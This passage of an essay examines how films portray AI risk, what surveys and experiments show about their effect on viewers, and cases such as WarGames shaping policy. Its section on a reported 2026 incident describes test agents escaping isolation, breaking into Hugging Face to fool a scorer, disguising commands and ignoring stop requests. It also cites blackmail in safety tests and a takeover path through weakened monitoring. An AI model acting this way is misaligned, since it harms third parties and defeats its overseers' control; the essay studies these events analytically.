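The films also left out methods for evaluating risk, ways to manage job losses, and laws on who is liable when AI does harm. The count exaggerates the gap, because some recommendations, such as educating legislators about AI or funding research, would be poor subjects for a film.

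Noessel could explain most of the gaps. Building AI is slow and repetitive, so films reduce it to a montage. But he had no idea why films ignored the recommendation to find measurements that show when an AI system is becoming dangerous. He thought the established formulas of police and courtroom dramas should make such stories easy to write.

Noessel calls his tagging more of a craft than a science, and another person might have found different takeaways in the same shows. He also helped write the manifesto with the most matches. Of the 120 shows, 103 were US productions or co-productions, so the results mostly describe American shows.

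He places *The Terminator* among the ten most accurate shows, partly because Skynet illustrates why people need to be able to shut an AI down. Elsewhere he blames the series for keeping the idea of inherently evil AI alive. His analysis could support either judgement of the series, depending on whether a viewer gives more weight to the dialogue about pulling the plug or to the metal skeletons.

### What the plots leave out

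Four parts of the technical concern are almost entirely missing from these films.

**How training produces goals.** In films, a machine's purpose comes from an order, a set of laws or a sudden awakening. Noessel complains that films rarely explain why a good machine is good or a bad one is bad. *Ex Machina* comes closest to showing training, because Nathan builds Ava's mind with data from his search engine, but the film never shows how that made her want to escape. When a story leaves out training, viewers can blame the general who gave the order or the inventor who was careless. They don't learn that a careful team could reward good results for months and still end up with a system that pursues something else.

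**Many copies of one system.** A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they may share the same faults. Films tend to show one mind controlling many bodies instead. *Gendered AI*, another series on Noessel's website, notes that VIKI controls the NS-5 robots in *I, Robot*. Destroying VIKI therefore frees them all. Separate copies of a model have no central controller, so stopping one leaves the others running. Samantha's thousands of conversations in *Her* are closer to this, but they matter in the film mainly because they hurt the man who loves her.

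**Commercial competition.** Many films feature greedy companies, such as the one in *Alien*, and the television episode "Autofac" has an automated factory whose AI maximises sales after an apocalypse. A viewer could conclude that better executives would solve the problem. Competition is harder to solve, because a company with responsible executives may still rush its safety tests if it expects a rival to release a similar system first. Colossus has a Soviet rival, but the two machines join forces early in the film, and the rivalry between their governments stops mattering.

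**Slow loss of control.** *WALL-E* begins centuries after people handed control to machines, and *The Matrix* begins long after humans lost their war with them. Both skip the years in which people could still have changed course. Christiano's first scenario takes place entirely in those years, as AI systems improve official figures that mean less and less. A film could show this through one police force or hospital, but it would have to keep the audience interested in a disaster that none of the characters can see.

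### The attack on Hugging Face

The films can be compared with a real event, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several AI models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed them to do this.

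OpenAI let three outsiders spend a total of six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. Two were employees of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack.

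In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, reports that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to work out the answers to the test, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. Cotra had initially assumed that they were stealing the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the break-in that way.

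The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but agrees that many agents kept going because of the scorer, days after they had found the right answer.

*WarGames* is probably the closest of the famous films. In both the film and the real incident, machines trying to succeed in an exercise attack something real. But the film's computer can't tell the exercise from reality, while some of the agents could. One noted that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and gave the goal as a reason to continue. Another paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. These notes are hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that such agents were doing exactly what people had asked.

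The agents also resemble HAL, because they put a task ahead of limits that people expected them to respect. But the attack didn't start with a threat to switch them off, so the tests in which Claude blackmailed an engineer match that part of *2001* better. The agents were trying to pass a test, a much smaller goal than those in the films, such as HAL's mission to Jupiter or Colossus's world peace. Films may have led people to look for danger in machines with grand ambitions, but here an ordinary task led to an attack.

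Brumfiel compared the incident to *Ex Machina* because OpenAI had given the agents a task and nobody had predicted how they would go about it. Like Ava, the agents tried to deceive their tester. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised one command as another. But the agents were trying to fool a piece of software, whereas Ava manipulates a lonely man. The investigators could also read much of what the agents wrote while working out what to do, and Caleb has no similar record of Ava's thinking.

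Two of the subjects missing from the films were central to the incident. One was training. OpenAI found that the training of one of the models had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test environment, and that these attempts had become more common as the training went on. It thinks this may have contributed to the attack. The agents also rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

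The other was the large number of agents. They divided up the work, got in each other's way, ignored requests to stop, and pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. VIKI, by contrast, is a single mind controlling many bodies. Colossus finds another machine to work with, but it doesn't have to negotiate with hundreds.

Nobody died, and the agents got hold of only a limited amount of private data. They had no robot bodies, made no demands and didn't resist when OpenAI stopped the tests. But OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what the agents were doing. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. A film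 about people who see separate warning signs and fail to connect them would fill the gap that Noessel couldn't explain.

In Cotra's personal opinion, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and eventually control the development of later systems. This scenario is much closer to the plot of *AI 2027* than to that of *The Terminator*.

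The agents had already shown some of the abilities this would take, but they hadn't shown a desire for lasting power, and Cotra accepts that they weren't pursuing a long-term plan. One reader of her essay suggested that they were just trying very hard to complete the task and had come to hide information because it helped. This explanation is less alarming, but a system could resist control for that reason alone. Cotra also worries that agents could hide their actions better next time if they were trying to fool human investigators as well as a scorer.

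## Whether films change what viewers believe about AI

A film that describes the danger accurately still fails as a warning if it doesn't change what its viewers believe. People who argue about AI films tend to assume the films are influential, and social scientists have tried to measure that influence with surveys, experiments and interviews. They have good evidence that people use films to picture and describe dangerous AI, but little evidence that films change how much people support or oppose AI.

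### How a film might change a mind

Researchers have two main explanations of how stories influence people, narrative transportation and cultivation. Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Someone absorbed in *Ex Machina* is wondering whether Ava will escape, and probably isn't asking whether data from a search engine could produce a mind like hers. Absorbed viewers raise fewer objections, so they may accept an idea they would have questioned in an article. Psychologists measure absorption with questionnaires. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had viewers rate six statements, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", from 1 to 7. If transportation matters, one film can change a belief, and the most absorbed viewers' beliefs should change the most.

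Cultivation is much slower. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. The effect comes from seeing similar things for years, so no single programme matters much. Gerbner wrote about television as a whole, but later researchers applied the idea to single genres, as Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. If cultivation shapes views of AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction should think differently about AI from people who watch little, and their views should be closer to what the genre usually shows.

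Brewer and colleagues asked whether watching science fiction made any difference to viewers' beliefs about AI. They didn't predict a direction, because regular viewers see Data, the loyal android in *Star Trek*, as well as Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

Science fiction may also influence beliefs less than other stories do. Appel and colleagues cite experiments in which people read a story and then answered questions about the real world. Readers used information from fantastic stories, but less than from ordinary ones. People may keep what they learn from a film with time travel separate from what they know about computers.

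### What people have seen and what they fear

Most Americans have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 American poll in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of the AI films listed, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58 per cent of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure combines the three, so we can't tell how much came from films.

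Cave and colleagues asked 1,078 people in the UK about the eight hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's catalogue. They described the uprising mildly, as AI that might enable computers to become more powerful than people, so someone could agree without expecting a war. People rated how worrying or exciting they found each idea, and how likely they thought it was, on ten-point scales. The table counts only the three points nearest "concerned" or "likely".

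| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The four ideas that most people had heard of are also the four that most people thought likely. Cultivation would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Journalists may write about machines taking jobs because machines are taking some jobs, in which case people would hear about it and believe it even without films. People who already expect something may also be more likely to remember hearing about it.

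Only 20 per cent of people had heard that humans might come to prefer AI to each other, but 51 per cent found the idea worrying, as many as worried about obsolescence. People can evidently fear an idea the first time they hear it, without having seen it in films for years.

Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, but didn't ask which films they had watched. Of the 622 people who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, perhaps partly because of films, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of the 14 named Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*.

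### Why correlation isn't enough

Suppose a survey found that the people who watched the most science fiction films were also the most afraid of AI. The films might have frightened them, but people who were already afraid might also choose films about the things they fear, or a third factor, such as age, might affect both what people watch and their views on AI. If the people who watched the most were instead the least afraid, the result would be just as hard to interpret. People who love technology may watch more science fiction and also like AI more, which could hide a small frightening effect of the films.

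For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) ran focus groups and a national survey in the United States with 1,222 responses. They found that people's beliefs about AI in films and television were related to their beliefs about real AI. This might be because people learn about AI from films, or equally because people who think real AI is dangerous find *The Terminator* more realistic.

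Brewer and colleagues reduced the problem by surveying 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times, people said how much they supported developing AI and publicly funding AI research, and whether they wanted to ban AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). They could then test whether people who watched more science fiction had changed their minds more between the two surveys, after allowing for differences in party, religion, education, income and other characteristics.

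People who watched more science fiction did not become detectably more supportive of AI. Viewing was measured at four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Among people who started with the same support score, each step up went with 0.02 points more support in the autumn, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was larger for technology news. People who followed it nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than similar people who rarely followed it, and most AI coverage at the time was favourable.

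In March the researchers had also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. These people were no more opposed to AI than anyone else. But the 13 per cent who mentioned a danger, such as machines taking over, constant surveillance or lost jobs, scored 0.26 points lower than similar people who didn't.

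The lack of an overall effect may hide opposite effects on different people. Brewer and colleagues found that the link between science fiction and attitudes depended on how much people followed technology news and how much they talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. If both are scored from 0 for rarely to 3 for nearly every day, their figures give:

change in support for each step up in science fiction viewing = 0.02 + (0.06 × news) − (0.09 × talk)

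Each step goes with 0.20 points more support for someone who follows the news nearly every day but rarely talks about technology, and 0.25 points less for someone who talks about technology nearly every day but rarely follows the news. Favourable news might remind viewers of the helpful machines they have seen, while conversations might remind them of the frightening ones. But including these combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes, so they don't support the idea that films have a large effect.

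The survey also can't measure the effect of a lifetime of films. A person who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 and had distrusted computers ever since would have given distrustful answers in both March and the autumn, so the survey would have shown no change.

### Experiments with reminders and pictures

An experiment avoids the problem that people choose for themselves whether to watch. If researchers decide at random who watches, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the viewing.

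In a 2018 study, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films affect American opinion about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. As Young and Carpenter describe in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series on a list of hits they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the list would remind them of the films, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

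Neither the phrase nor the reminder significantly changed opinion overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just gone through the list.

The correlation between viewing and opposition doesn't show that science fiction caused the opposition, because people weren't randomly assigned to watch it. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the reminder was assigned at random. It suggests that fans have something in mind that makes them warier of the weapons when they think of it. However, the effect appeared only among the keenest fans, a small part of the sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

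Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike these weapons for reasons that have little to do with films. When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections. The conclusion is reasonable for campaign slogans but less secure for films in general, because nearly everyone in both halves of the sample had presumably grown up seeing killer robots on screen. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines have the same limitation. If a small reminder changes nothing, films may have no influence, or they may have had their full effect years earlier.

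Film images may affect viewers more when they match the accompanying text. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment led by Bingaman, in which people saw either menacing AI characters, such as Skynet and the *Avengers* villain Ultron, or harmless helper robots. They also read text presenting AI either as a source of progress or as a danger that could get out of control. Support for AI was highest among people who saw helper robots and read about progress, and lowest among those who saw menacing characters and read about danger. This gives some support to the Future of Life Institute's complaint about articles illustrated with the Terminator, at least when the article is also about a threat.

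Obozintsev, in a thesis at the University of Delaware, tested similar messages about progress and danger and found that they had little effect on people's opinions of AI. But when participants described AI in their own words, they repeatedly mentioned threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment, so films seemed to have supplied some of what they had to say about it.

### An experiment with a whole film

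A reminder lasts a few seconds, so it is a poor substitute for watching a film. Appel and colleagues showed 56 students a full-length film. They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same summer about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. All the students answered questions about service robots for elderly people after the film and again online about two weeks later.

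The students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what such robots might do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher, also on a five-point scale, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time if the film had no effect. Two weeks later the difference was 0.12 points.

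Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students who had a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted better with their own lives and principles, and students who felt that were more willing to use one. Multiplying the strength of the three links gives the size of the indirect effect:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points

Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between answers students gave in the same sitting, and a student who already liked the idea of robots might have reported understanding them better. The indirect effect is also larger than the total difference of 0.16, so something else about the film must have made students less willing. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it.

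The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds of a point. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of viewers, so a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference as small as 0.16 would need about 1,100 viewers, roughly twenty times as many. Few researchers have the resources to show a film to that many people and follow up with them a fortnight later, which may be why there are so few experiments like this one.

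The results don't support the theory of transportation either. The students found the two films equally absorbing, and *Robot and Frank* had no greater effect on those it absorbed most. This result is also weak because there were so few students.

*Robot and Frank* is about a friendly robot, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about the dangers of human arrogance might have had more negative results. But the gain in clarity may carry over to stories about rogue AI. A film can apparently give people a definite idea of a machine they have never met, and the idea can last at least two weeks, though much of it will be wrong if the film is *The Terminator*.

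### Films and novels on other subjects

Experiments show that films can change political attitudes. In *Moving Pictures*, Adkins and Castle (2014) randomly assigned people to watch a popular film with no political message, a subtle one, or a strong, explicit one. The political films changed viewers' attitudes, and the change lasted. The effect didn't depend on viewers' party or political knowledge, and it was largest on issues that the news media hadn't already framed.

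AI films probably had their best chance to influence people decades ago, when hardly anyone had read about AI in a newspaper. Viewers now have years of news coverage to compare with a film, and many of them use AI at work. An experiment that shows an old AI film to today's adults might therefore find a smaller effect than the film had when it came out.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no sign that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, although critics often say that dystopian fiction makes people cynical about politics.

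In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor sets out to destroy the research that will lead to Skynet, and the audience is on her side. If Jones and Paris's result holds for films like that, their most important effect could be to make violence seem easier to justify, and a researcher who asked viewers only how likely an AI takeover was would miss it. Finding violence easier to justify in a questionnaire is very different from committing it, but that would still be a bad effect for a warning to have, and none of the studies of AI films looked for it.

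### Newer tests of messages about AI risk

More recent research on persuasion about AI risk has mostly used news items, talks and arguments. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of existential risk, asked people to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10, showed them a media item, and asked again. This method is quick and cheap, but people who answer the same question twice in one sitting can easily guess what the researchers hope to see.

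The closest thing to a test of an AI-risk story was a survey at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a fictional AI takeover. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. By the end, half of them put the risk of extinction or severe loss of human power at 70 per cent or more if AI development continued unimpeded. But all of them had chosen to attend, and they heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and answers to questions. It is therefore unclear how much the story contributed, or whether people who would never attend such an event would react the same way.

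None of these researchers randomly assigned people to watch a film about a rogue AI and then asked them some weeks later how likely they thought such a disaster was. That experiment would be the most useful test of the argument about films.

### The imagination gap

Interviews can show how people use a film, though they can't measure its effect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and the other 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had become popular. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the student actually expected, a distinction most surveys don't make.

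The students described bad futures easily. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*, and about a third used a title in place of a description, expecting the interviewer to know what they meant. When asked for a very negative future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" They had more trouble describing good futures, hoping for better healthcare or more security but saying little about how people would live. Many described a slightly more convenient present, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. Only a few mentioned a positive example from science fiction.

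Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Some who said the opposite seemed to be expressing a hope, because they thought people ought to be optimistic.

Of the 60 Hungarian students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting, compared with 11 per cent of Brewer and colleagues' respondents and about 2 per cent of the people who described AI for Cave and colleagues. The students talked for at least half an hour, and being asked to imagine a disaster could remind them of one from a film, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that films had influenced them more. The three figures suggest that people turn to films mainly when they have to picture something that hasn't happened.

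A person doesn't need to have seen a film to use it this way. Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students believed that science fiction hadn't influenced them at all, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. Someone who never watches the genre may have picked up the same ideas from jokes and pictures online. If so, surveys that compare heavy viewers with light viewers will understate films' overall influence.

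Vicsek and Pinter define the gap as a result of the many dystopian stories in circulation, but the interviews can't establish that cause. One student suggested that a bad future offers more material for a story than a world in which everybody is happy. If that is right, people would find bad futures easier to describe even if they had never seen a film. Interviews in Japan, where fiction more often portrays AI as a friend, might help to separate the two explanations. The Budapest sample was also small, young and well educated, so its percentages don't apply to Hungarians in general.

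Still, the gap matters to anyone who wants the public to help decide what AI should be for, because people who can describe only what they want to avoid have little to say when a company or government offers them a plan. A few students asked for hopeful stories for this reason, and one complained that people were "not developing technology for a future we want".

### Milder versions of the plot

The students expected something very different from what they could imagine. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Nearly everyone else believed that the films exaggerate something true. They expected a milder version of the problem, or thought the dramatic version was 100 or 200 years away. A few felt better about AI because the films were so relentlessly negative, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

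Yudkowsky's complaint that people treat *The Terminator* as though it had really happened looks too strong for these students, who knew that film-makers need conflict and allowed for it. One thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* as soon as the interview began, but decided on reflection that events wouldn't go that way. Yudkowsky's other point, that films determine which futures people think about at all, fits the interviews well, because the students had trouble thinking of anything else even though they rejected the plots.

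It is sensible for viewers to expect a milder version of what a film shows if the film exaggerates, but they have to guess which parts are exaggerated. A student who scales down everything in *The Terminator* might end up worrying about a few dangerous robots in the distant future. Someone who followed the technical argument would dismiss the robots but still worry about extinction. Believing the danger is a century away may be worse for a warning than disbelieving it, because people who think a threat is real but remote can agree with the warning and do nothing. Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem far off.

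Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film, which is what Piper feared. The interviews make this plausible, but they inferred it from their results and didn't test it.

Experience with real AI seems to weaken films' influence on what people think about it. In 2021–22, some students had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri, and films were often their main source of ideas about AI. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or a similar system, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films more plausible, while others thought using it had shown how much the films exaggerated. The researchers interviewed different students each time, so they can't tell whether any individual's views changed.

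### Attitudes and actions

Across the surveys, experiments and interviews, films come readily to mind when people talk about AI, but thinking of a film rarely goes with opposing the technology. Brewer and colleagues' respondents who named a film were no more hostile than the rest, most of the Hungarian students didn't expect the plots they described to come true, and Young and Carpenter's reminder affected only dedicated fans. Films are therefore unlikely to create either mass panic or mass support for AI safety.

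Nearly all of these researchers measured attitudes. Brewer and colleagues asked about funding and bans, which are policies a government could adopt, but it takes little effort to support a ban in a survey. Appel and colleagues asked students whether they would use a care robot, a decision most of them won't face for fifty years. None of the researchers checked whether anyone who had seen a film later wrote to a politician or gave money to a cause.

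Many people also doubt that anything they did would matter. In Cave and colleagues' survey, 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought companies would go ahead whatever the public wanted, and others said that nobody would ever ask their opinion. A more convincing film wouldn't remove that doubt.

These studies sampled students and the general public, and Vicsek and Pinter excluded anyone who was studying science or technology or working in IT. The studies therefore provide little evidence about officials and engineers, who have more influence over AI.

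## Whether officials and engineers have acted on warnings in films

People who think films have influenced officials tend to cite the same few cases, nearly all American. It is usually easy to check whether an official saw the film before making a decision, but much harder to show that the film influenced the decision, because other people were often already pressing for the same outcome.

### WarGames and the computer security directive

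*WarGames* is the best-documented case. Kaplan (2016), a journalist who wrote a history of cyber war, describes President Reagan recounting the plot at a White House meeting in June 1983. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a policy on protecting government computers and communications.

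Official records confirm some of this. The White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), a log of his movements, lists the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June and a meeting with congressional leaders about arms talks on 8 June. It doesn't record what anyone said. Reagan's own *Diary Entry* for that weekend (1983) describes other activities but doesn't mention the film. The exchange with Vessey therefore rests on Kaplan's account.

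Other people were working on computer security before and after Reagan asked his question:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The computer scientist Willis Ware warns that networked computers are insecure |
| November 1977 | The White House adopts a policy on protecting telecommunications |
| 3 June 1983 | *WarGames* opens |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches it |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan asks Vessey about it |
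| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets to rewrite the 1977 policy |
| 6 September 1983 | The group receives a draft that also covers computers |
| 17 October 1983 | Congress's auditors call for a comprehensive security policy |
| April 1984 | A House subcommittee reports on computer security |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |

The working group's first meeting is known from a CIA official's note attached to an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official told a superior that adding computers had significantly changed the policy's scope, and reported controversy over the role of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. The note doesn't mention *WarGames*.

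Reagan's question may have led someone to add computers to the draft less than three months later. But anyone rewriting a 1977 telecommunications policy in 1983 would probably have had to consider computers anyway. The final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), justifies covering both technologies on the grounds that the distinction between them was beginning to disappear. It names foreign governments, terrorists and criminals as the threats.

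In *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), Congress's auditors at the GAO testified that agencies faced a growing risk of losing data because they kept more of it on computers. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found that Reagan's directive was in line with the main recommendations of the House subcommittee.

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that congressional committees screened clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law on hacking. Pressure from Congress is therefore not clearly separate from the film's influence.

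The film's warning came from Ware, an expert who had spent years telling the Defense Department that a network is only as secure as its weakest part. BRG's *Nervous System* recounts how he assured the film's writers that their plot was realistic. He told them that military staff left connections open so they could work from home at weekends. According to Bankston, the department had ignored him until the same warning reached it through the president.

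*WarGames* reached President Reagan partly through luck and a family connection that few film-makers have. Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers, told MEL Magazine that the Reagans had been regular dinner guests of his parents. Shortly before the film opened, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the screening the next day.

The officials acted only on the warning in *WarGames* about break-ins. Reagan wanted to know whether someone could break into military computers, and NSDD-145 deals with interception and unauthorised access. It has no rules for a computer that pursues the wrong goal, which is the part of the film closest to misalignment. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was a model for the film's hero, believes that both superpowers gave humans more control over nuclear weapons because of the film, but he offers no evidence.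 General James Hartinger, who ran the American air defence command, told the writers before the film was made that he wanted people to stay in control.

The directive was also controversial because it put the NSA in charge of securing other agencies' computers, and Congress passed a law to take that power away. The directive's main committee seems to have formed, although MEL Magazine claims that privacy concerns prevented it. Officials were issuing rules under the directive in 1986, including the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*.

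*WarGames* probably made computer security a presidential concern sooner than it otherwise would have been, and it may have broadened the government's computer security policy. There is much less reason to think the government would have had no such policy without the film.

### The Day After

People often cite the television film *The Day After* as proof that a film can change a leader's mind. It depicts a nuclear war that destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and has no AI in it. Reagan watched a tape of it on 10 October 1983, and about 100 million Americans saw the broadcast on 20 November. Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

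*The Day After* upset Reagan, but he used it to support his existing policy of deterrence. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called the film "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration planned to "take it over" and present it as a reason to "keep on doing what we're doing".

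The November entry also contains an idea closer to the reversal Craig describes. Reagan wrote that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. He didn't connect this with the film, and he had other reasons to be thinking about it:

- In 1982 he had received briefings on American nuclear war plans. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes an outline for them which estimated that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million people.
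- On 18 November 1983 itself, he had what he called a "most sobering" briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He had asked for that plan two years earlier.
- That same month, a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 alarmed Soviet officials. When Reagan learned of the danger, he called the events "really scary", according to the National Security Archive.

Reagan later wrote that perhaps the Soviets were "scared of us" and that he would like to meet them face to face (National Security Archive, 2013). Mark Weinberg, a press aide who often watched films with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that films had not influenced the president's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. Reagan's diary mostly supports Weinberg, though a loyal aide might be expected to deny such influence.

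The film could instead have influenced policy through voters. Researchers planned surveys in advance to measure its effect on the public. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned people across the country on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after the film. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Their questions included whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war. Surveying people on the same evening makes it easier to separate the film's effects from those of other news, but misses slower effects that a longer gap could capture.

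According to Powell, surveys show that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film was broadcast. A film about a danger may be a result of public fear as much as a cause of it.

### The asteroid films

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gives two films some of the credit for the search for dangerous asteroids. In an interview quoted by skluug, he says that people saw a comet hit Jupiter, and then *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* caught the public's attention, which coincided with political support for the search.

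The dates suggest that the comet that hit Jupiter in July 1994 did more than *Deep Impact* or *Armageddon* to prompt NASA's search for asteroids. Scientists had proposed a systematic search to NASA in 1992, and in the month the comet hit, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find the largest objects that might hit the Earth. In May 1998 NASA told Congress that it aimed to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. *Deep Impact* opened the same month and *Armageddon* in July. The goal had been in preparation for years, so neither film can have prompted it, though the publicity may have made it easier to announce the goal and pay for the search.

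The films had more time to influence later decisions. In 2005 Congress told NASA to look for near-Earth objects as small as 140 metres across, but by then many other things could also have affected that decision.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that the advisers on the asteroid films wanted to reduce the "giggle factor". He believes they succeeded and that the films helped bring about public hearings. He calls it the "WarGames Effect" when scientists help make a frightening film that also shows people they can prevent the disaster. If he is right, a film can make a danger sound less silly, whereas Kelsey Piper thinks *The Terminator* made AI risk sound sillier.

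However, the threat from asteroids is unusually easy to act on. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths, and no company loses money when a telescope finds one. Slowing AI development would cost powerful companies a great deal, and experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Ord isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

### Mission: Impossible and the 2023 order

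The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) is an AI that has escaped human control and tricks a Russian submarine into destroying itself. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David, and on 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, the order required companies building the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government.

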